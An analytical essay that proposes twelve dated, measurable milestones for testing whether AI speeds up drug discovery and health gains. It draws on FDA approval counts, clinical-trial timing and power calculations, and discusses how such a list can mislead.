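The count also gives every drug the same weight. The FDA identified only 20 of the 46 drugs from 2025 as first in their class, meaning they work differently from existing treatments. It notes that some drugs it classifies as new closely resemble ones it has already approved. The 40th approval of 2026 was Pixclara, an imaging agent that helps doctors tell a returning brain tumor from the aftereffects of treatment. It added one to the count, as would a pill that prevented Alzheimer's. If a few such pills made dozens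 of other drugs unnecessary, approvals could fall while health improved.

Approvals can also stay flat because the FDA is short of staff. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the agency is still recovering from a mass departure in 2025. Even if the number of good applications increased tenfold, approvals would not increase tenfold without enough staff to review them.

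Whoever writes the milestone has to name one count of new drugs and keep to it. Lanier (2026), in *US FDA caps 2025 with December high of 27 drug approvals*, gives a total of 226 for 2025, using the trade publication BioWorld's broader definition. Switching from the FDA's 46 to BioWorld's 226 would show a nearly fivefold rise even if no additional drugs had been approved. Trends also differ between counts. The British Pharmacological Society's *Novel drugs approved by the EMA, the FDA and the MHRA* counts new drugs across American, European and British regulators, and its total fell by 34% between 2023 and 2025, while the FDA's fell by 15%. The count for a past year can also change because the FDA sometimes reclassifies a drug, which may be why its chart now shows 54 drugs for 2023 while SCI gives 55.

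### Why delay is the central problem

Approvals and death rates can't show a speed-up until its products reach patients. Amodei and his critics disagree mainly about how long this takes, with the critics pointing to slow experiments and trials.

McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay from November 2024, concentrates on the laboratory and deliberately leaves out trials. Cloning a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in nearly every molecular biology experiment, takes up to a week, and human cells divide about once a day. The price of made-to-order DNA fell from about $20 per base (one letter of the sequence) in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. At that price, the DNA for a protein of 1,000 amino acids costs about $300, which limits how many AI-designed proteins a laboratory can test. McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques,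 whose team spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had ruined an experiment, a problem that a robot following instructions perfectly could miss.

Suppose each round of a project takes a week of cloning, a week of growing and testing cells, and two weeks of planning and analysis. If AI did the planning and analysis instantly, a round would take two weeks instead of four, which would only double the speed. Amodei answers that AI would also choose better experiments and learn more from each one. If a project then needed 4 rounds instead of 20, it would take 8 weeks instead of 80, which is the full tenfold gain. The dispute about laboratories therefore depends largely on how many rounds AI can eliminate. McCarty doubts that it can eliminate many soon, because biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it.

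Clinical trials take up more of a drug's development time than laboratory work. The Petrie-Flom Center article by Epstein and Niazi discusses an Anthropic model intended to help design drugs ten times faster. They write that if the whole process sped up that much, 10 to 15 years could shrink to little more than one, but they expect testing and approval to become the limiting steps. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) puts the whole process at 12 to 15 years, including a median of 8.3 years for clinical development. Making everything before the trials ten times faster would reduce the total to about 9 years, which is 1.4 to 1.7 times faster than today. OpenAI also cites an estimate that AI tools could cut the clinical phase by more than 20%. Adding a 20% cut would bring the total to about 7 years, roughly half of today's.

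OpenAI's figures also show that faster regulatory review can do little on its own. The FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, but trials lengthened from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 in 2014–2018.

*MIT Technology Review* went further on December 4, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). It argued that curing humanity's ills within Amodei's decade is impossible because drugs typically spend seven years in human testing, which no algorithm can skip. "Impossible" is too strong, because a drug that entered trials in early 2027 could still win approval almost three years before the deadline in Amodei's video. That would leave it very little time to change the health statistics, however. The magazine also noted that Isomorphic Labs had raised $5 billion in November without having begun a human trial.

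### What Amodei's replies would look like in practice

Amodei argues that strong drugs need smaller and faster trials. He also expects many projects to run in parallel, each needing only "a few tries". He thinks even the nine months it took to approve the COVID-19 vaccines was too slow, since two months might have been enough.

A drug approved in November 2026 allows a test of the first argument. Asundexian prevents second strokes, and its main trial enrolled 12,327 people for a median treatment of 14.2 months, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 9, 2026* (2026). Strokes occurred in 384 of 6,162 people on the drug and 518 of 6,165 on placebo, as The Priority Review's *Obesity, AstraZeneca, and Novartis* (2026) reports. That is 6.2% against 8.4%. To have a 90% chance of detecting such a difference, a trial needs about this many people in each group:

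n = 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who have a stroke in the two groups. For asundexian's effect, n is about 3,000. For a drug that prevented 90% of strokes, n would be about 160, so the whole trial would need 320 people instead of 6,000. Alternatively, a trial as large as asundexian's could detect such a drug less than two weeks after everyone had enrolled, because the placebo group would have had enough strokes by then.

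So Amodei is right that large effects can make trials much smaller or shorter, but small trials are poor at detecting side effects. If the drug killed one patient in 1,000, a group of 160 would have only a 15% chance of including at least one death from it.

Some outcomes also take years to appear, even when a drug works well. In Gazyva's kidney trial, 36% of patients on the drug were in complete remission after 104 weeks, against 6% on an older drug. By the same formula, 34 patients in each group could have been enough to detect a difference that large, but the result would still have taken two years. Giredestrant, a breast cancer drug approved the same month, is closer to the drugs Amodei complains about. Its trial included about 4,170 patients, and after three years 92.4% of those on giredestrant were still free of invasive disease, against 89.6% on standard treatment, according to The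 Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 23, 2026* (2026).

Running trials in parallel requires patients as well as computers. If 7,000 drugs entered Phase I each year and passed at today's rates, about 920 would go on to Phase III. With 1,000 patients per drug, those trials would need about 920,000 volunteers a year, ten times as many as now. Amodei's argument about parallel work therefore depends on his argument about strong effects, which would allow trials small enough to solve the shortage.

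Both sides expect things that people can observe:

| Disputed point | What would favor Amodei | What would favor his critics |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | AI-run projects find a drug candidate in a few rounds of experiments | Projects need as many rounds as before |
| Size of trials | Many new drugs prevent most of the deaths or relapses they target, and a few hundred patients are enough | Typical reductions stay at 20–30%, and trials still need thousands of patients |
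| Length of trials | The best drugs go from first human dose to approval in one to three years | Even the best drugs take seven years |
| Parallel work | Several times as many drugs enter trials, and the success rate holds | More drugs enter and more fail, or trials run short of patients |

The delay also determines how soon a list can be used to test the claim. Let d be the number of years before faster research begins to help patients, and k the speed-up after that. If medicine advances at its ordinary pace until then, T years bring d + k(T − d) years of ordinary progress, for T ≥ d. The table uses k = 10 and the measured 1.5% annual decline in cancer death rates.

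| Delay | Years of progress after 5 years | Years of progress after 10 years | Fall in cancer death rate after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 41 | 91 | 75% |
| 3 years | 23 | 73 | 67% |
| 5 years | 5 | 55 | 56% |
| 7 years | 5 | 37 | 43% |
| 10 years | 5 | 10 | 14% |

With a delay of five years or more, health statistics at the five-year mark would look the same as if AI had changed nothing. Even the one-year delay that Amodei considers realistic would reduce the progress made after five years from 50 years' worth to 41. With a seven-year delay, reaching 50 years of progress in ten would take a speed-up of about 14 times rather than ten. Only final outcomes can show that people are healthier, but these delays would make a list of final outcomes alone useless until well into the 2030s, so the list also needs early indicators.

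### Twelve milestones

This list mixes the two kinds. Its dates fit Amodei's November 2026 video and the aggressive timeline in his essay. The essay's start condition is that powerful AI exists, so a panel would vote each December on whether it does. If the panel voted yes in 2029, the readings planned for 2028, 2031 and 2036 would be repeated for 2031, 2034 and 2039, with the baselines also moved three years later.

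The secretary in the last column only looks up published numbers. "None" means that a milestone counts whether or not AI contributed.

| Milestone | Threshold | Source | Deadline | Attribution clause | Resolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trial applications (INDs) received by the FDA's drug center in a year | 6,000, up from just over 3,000 in 2025 | FDA annual report | 2028 | None | Secretary |
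| 2. Price of made-to-order DNA | $0.01 per base, down from about $0.10 | Price lists of three suppliers named in advance | End of 2028 | None | Secretary |
| 3. New drugs that entered human trials in 2027 or later and have started Phase III | 5, excluding products for a new epidemic | ClinicalTrials.gov and announcements of first doses | End of 2028 | None | Secretary |
| 4. AI-discovered drugs approved by the FDA from 2027 on | 6 | FDA approvals, with papers, patents and regulatory filings | End of 2030 | Machine learning proposed the final structure or the one that chemists refined | Three medicinal chemists |
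| 5. A new mechanism for editing genes, found by AI | 1, working in human cells in two independent laboratories | Dated logs and published methods | End of 2031, with evidence until 2034 | The log shows that AI identified the mechanism before anyone tested it | Five gene-editing researchers |
| 6. Novel drugs, vaccines, and cell and gene therapies approved by the FDA, averaged over three years | Twice the 2023–2025 average, then five times | Both FDA centers | 2029–2031, then 2034–2036 | None | Secretary |
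| 7. Share of novel drugs that at least halved the bad outcome measured in their main trial | Twice the 2025 share | FDA approval notices and labels | 2029–2031 | None | Three biostatisticians |
| 8. Median FDA review time for novel drugs | 5 months, down from about 10 | FDA | 2031 | None | Secretary |
| 9. Age-adjusted U.S. cancer death rate | 53% below 2026 | National Center for Health Statistics | 2036 | None | Three cancer epidemiologists |
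| 10. Age-adjusted U.S. heart disease death rate | 50% below 2026 | National Center for Health Statistics | 2036 | None | Secretary |
| 11. New dementia cases per 1,000 people aged 75–84 | 50% below 2026 | Health and Retirement Study | 2036 | None | Three dementia researchers |
| 12. Age-adjusted U.S. death rate at ages 65–84 | 36% below 2026, with heart disease, cancer and all other diseases each down at least 25% | National Center for Health Statistics | 2036 | None | Secretary |

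Milestone 3 is the best early test of faster trials. Successful drugs spend an average of 5.9 years in Phases I and II, so at the ordinary pace very few should start Phase III within two years. The milestone counts from a drug's first human dose because the usual statistic, the average development time of newly approved drugs, changes slowly. Most drugs approved in 2029 will have entered trials long before powerful AI could have affected them.

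Milestone 7 tests whether drugs are becoming strong enough for the small trials Amodei expects. Giredestrant and asundexian would fail it, with reductions of 30% and 26%. Bezuclastinib, approved the same month for a rare digestive-tract tumor, would pass because adding it to an older drug halved the risk of tumor growth or death. The biostatisticians should apply the rule to the 46 drugs from 2025 before forecasting opens, to set the baseline and find cases the rule doesn't cover.

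Milestone 8 is a control for faster FDA review, which could raise approvals without AI. Halving a ten-month review would bring forward five months of approvals, about 24 products at the 2025 rate. Spread over three years, that is eight extra approvals a year, far too few to double the average, so faster review alone couldn't explain reaching milestone 6.

The fivefold level in milestone 6 and the 53% in milestone 9 both correspond to the lower end of Amodei's claim, 50 years of progress in ten. The 53% is what 50 years at the present trend would bring. The heart disease threshold is easier to meet, since it is equivalent to about 24 years of ordinary progress.

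### What to conclude in 2028, 2031 and 2036

A score such as "seven out of twelve" would be nearly meaningless, because cheap DNA would count as much as a collapse in cancer deaths. It is better to publish the patterns in advance:

| Reading | Supports compression | Supports ordinary progress | Supports neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Milestone 3, and either 1 or 2 | None of milestones 1–3 | Anything else, such as twice as many applications but no faster trials |
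| 2031 | Milestones 6 (twofold) and 7, and either 4 or 5 | Neither 6 nor 7, and at most two AI-discovered drugs approved | Anything else, such as six AI-discovered drugs but no rise in total approvals |
| 2036 | Milestones 6 (fivefold) and 9, and at least one of 10–12 | Approvals below twice the baseline, cancer death rate down less than 20%, and none of 10–12 | Anything else, such as a 30% fall in the cancer death rate |

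The 2028 results can show only whether the prediction is on schedule. If milestones 1–3 are all missed, that is mild evidence against the aggressive timeline, because millions of tireless researchers should have produced many more drug candidates within two years. If the number of applications doubles but milestone 3 is missed, that would suggest the critics were right about trials, at least so far.

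Six AI-discovered drugs among the usual number of approvals in 2031 would mean that companies had replaced older methods with AI without getting more medicines. This would be a commercial success for AI but not compression. Laboratory results for Milestone 5 may still be pending then. If so, the milestone counts as not reached, and the secretary revises the reading when the results arrive.

The 2036 reading has to wait until 2038 for its data. The cancer result can then be converted into years of ordinary progress:

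Years of progress = ln(share of the death rate remaining) / ln(0.985)

A 30% fall would mean 23.6 years of progress in ten, or 2.4 times the ordinary pace. That would be very good news for patients but well short of Amodei's claim. A 20% fall would mean about 15 years of progress, which could result from an unusually good decade. If the 2036 pattern supports compression but milestones 4 and 5 have both failed, medicine will have sped up, but there won't be good evidence that AI was responsible.

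Forecasters can make the readings more precise by publishing two probabilities for each milestone, one assuming compression and one assuming ordinary progress. If someone gives milestone 3 a 60% chance under compression and 5% under ordinary progress, a yes multiplies the odds of compression by 12, and a no multiplies them by 0.40/0.95 = 0.42. If these are the only two possibilities, someone who began with a 10% probability of compression would move to 57% after a yes or about 4% after a no. Publishing the numbers early prevents either side from claiming afterward to have expected the result.

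### How a list can mislead

An author can get the verdict they want by choosing which milestones to list. In 2025, 33 of the 46 novel drugs used at least one of the FDA's programs for faster development or review, so a milestone requiring an AI-discovered drug to enter such a program would sound impressive but be very easy to reach. An author can also make the list too hard, for example by requiring a life expectancy of 150 by 2036.

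Testing the list against past progress exposes many easy items. DNA became about 200 times cheaper between 2000 and 2020, when medical progress was ordinary, so milestone 2 could well be reached without compression. It stays on the list because McCarty's argument implies that expensive DNA holds research back, but it should have little weight. Another safeguard is to have a believer and a skeptic each choose half of the milestones, then drop any that both think are as likely under ordinary progress as under compression.

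Linked items are harder to notice. Milestones 3, 4 and 6 all depend on the FDA, and a law that loosened the rules for trials could help with all three. Suppose each yes, taken alone, would multiply the odds of compression by six. Treating the three as independent multiplies the odds by 216, which raises a 10% probability to 96%. If one change in the law produced all three, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability should rise to at most 40%. The health milestones also overlap, since cancer and heart disease cause a large share of deaths at ages 65–84. The patterns above reduce the problem by requiring different kinds of results, but readers should still look for a shared cause.

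Early indicators can also rise for years without anyone getting healthier. OpenAI describes "Eroom's law", the finding that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Over the same period, DNA sequencing improved a billionfold and one method of making molecules in bulk improved 800-fold. This contrast is the best historical argument against Amodei's belief that everything else in medicine mostly follows from better tools. He can fairly answer that those tools still needed human researchers, and that powerful AI would supply the researchers.

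Some encouraging indicators at AI drug companies have not been followed by success. Fortune reported in September 2025 that no drug discovered by Recursion had reached the market, and that BenevolentAI, whose software had identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19, had left the Amsterdam stock exchange after a major restructuring. A list that counted money raised or drug candidates announced would have recorded years of progress at both companies.

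The remedy is to set a deadline for each early success to be followed by a rise in the next stage. If trial applications double by 2028, the number of drugs starting Phase II should double by about 2031 and approvals by the mid-2030s, even if trials run no faster than they do today. If the next stage doesn't rise on time, the early success stops counting as evidence for compression.
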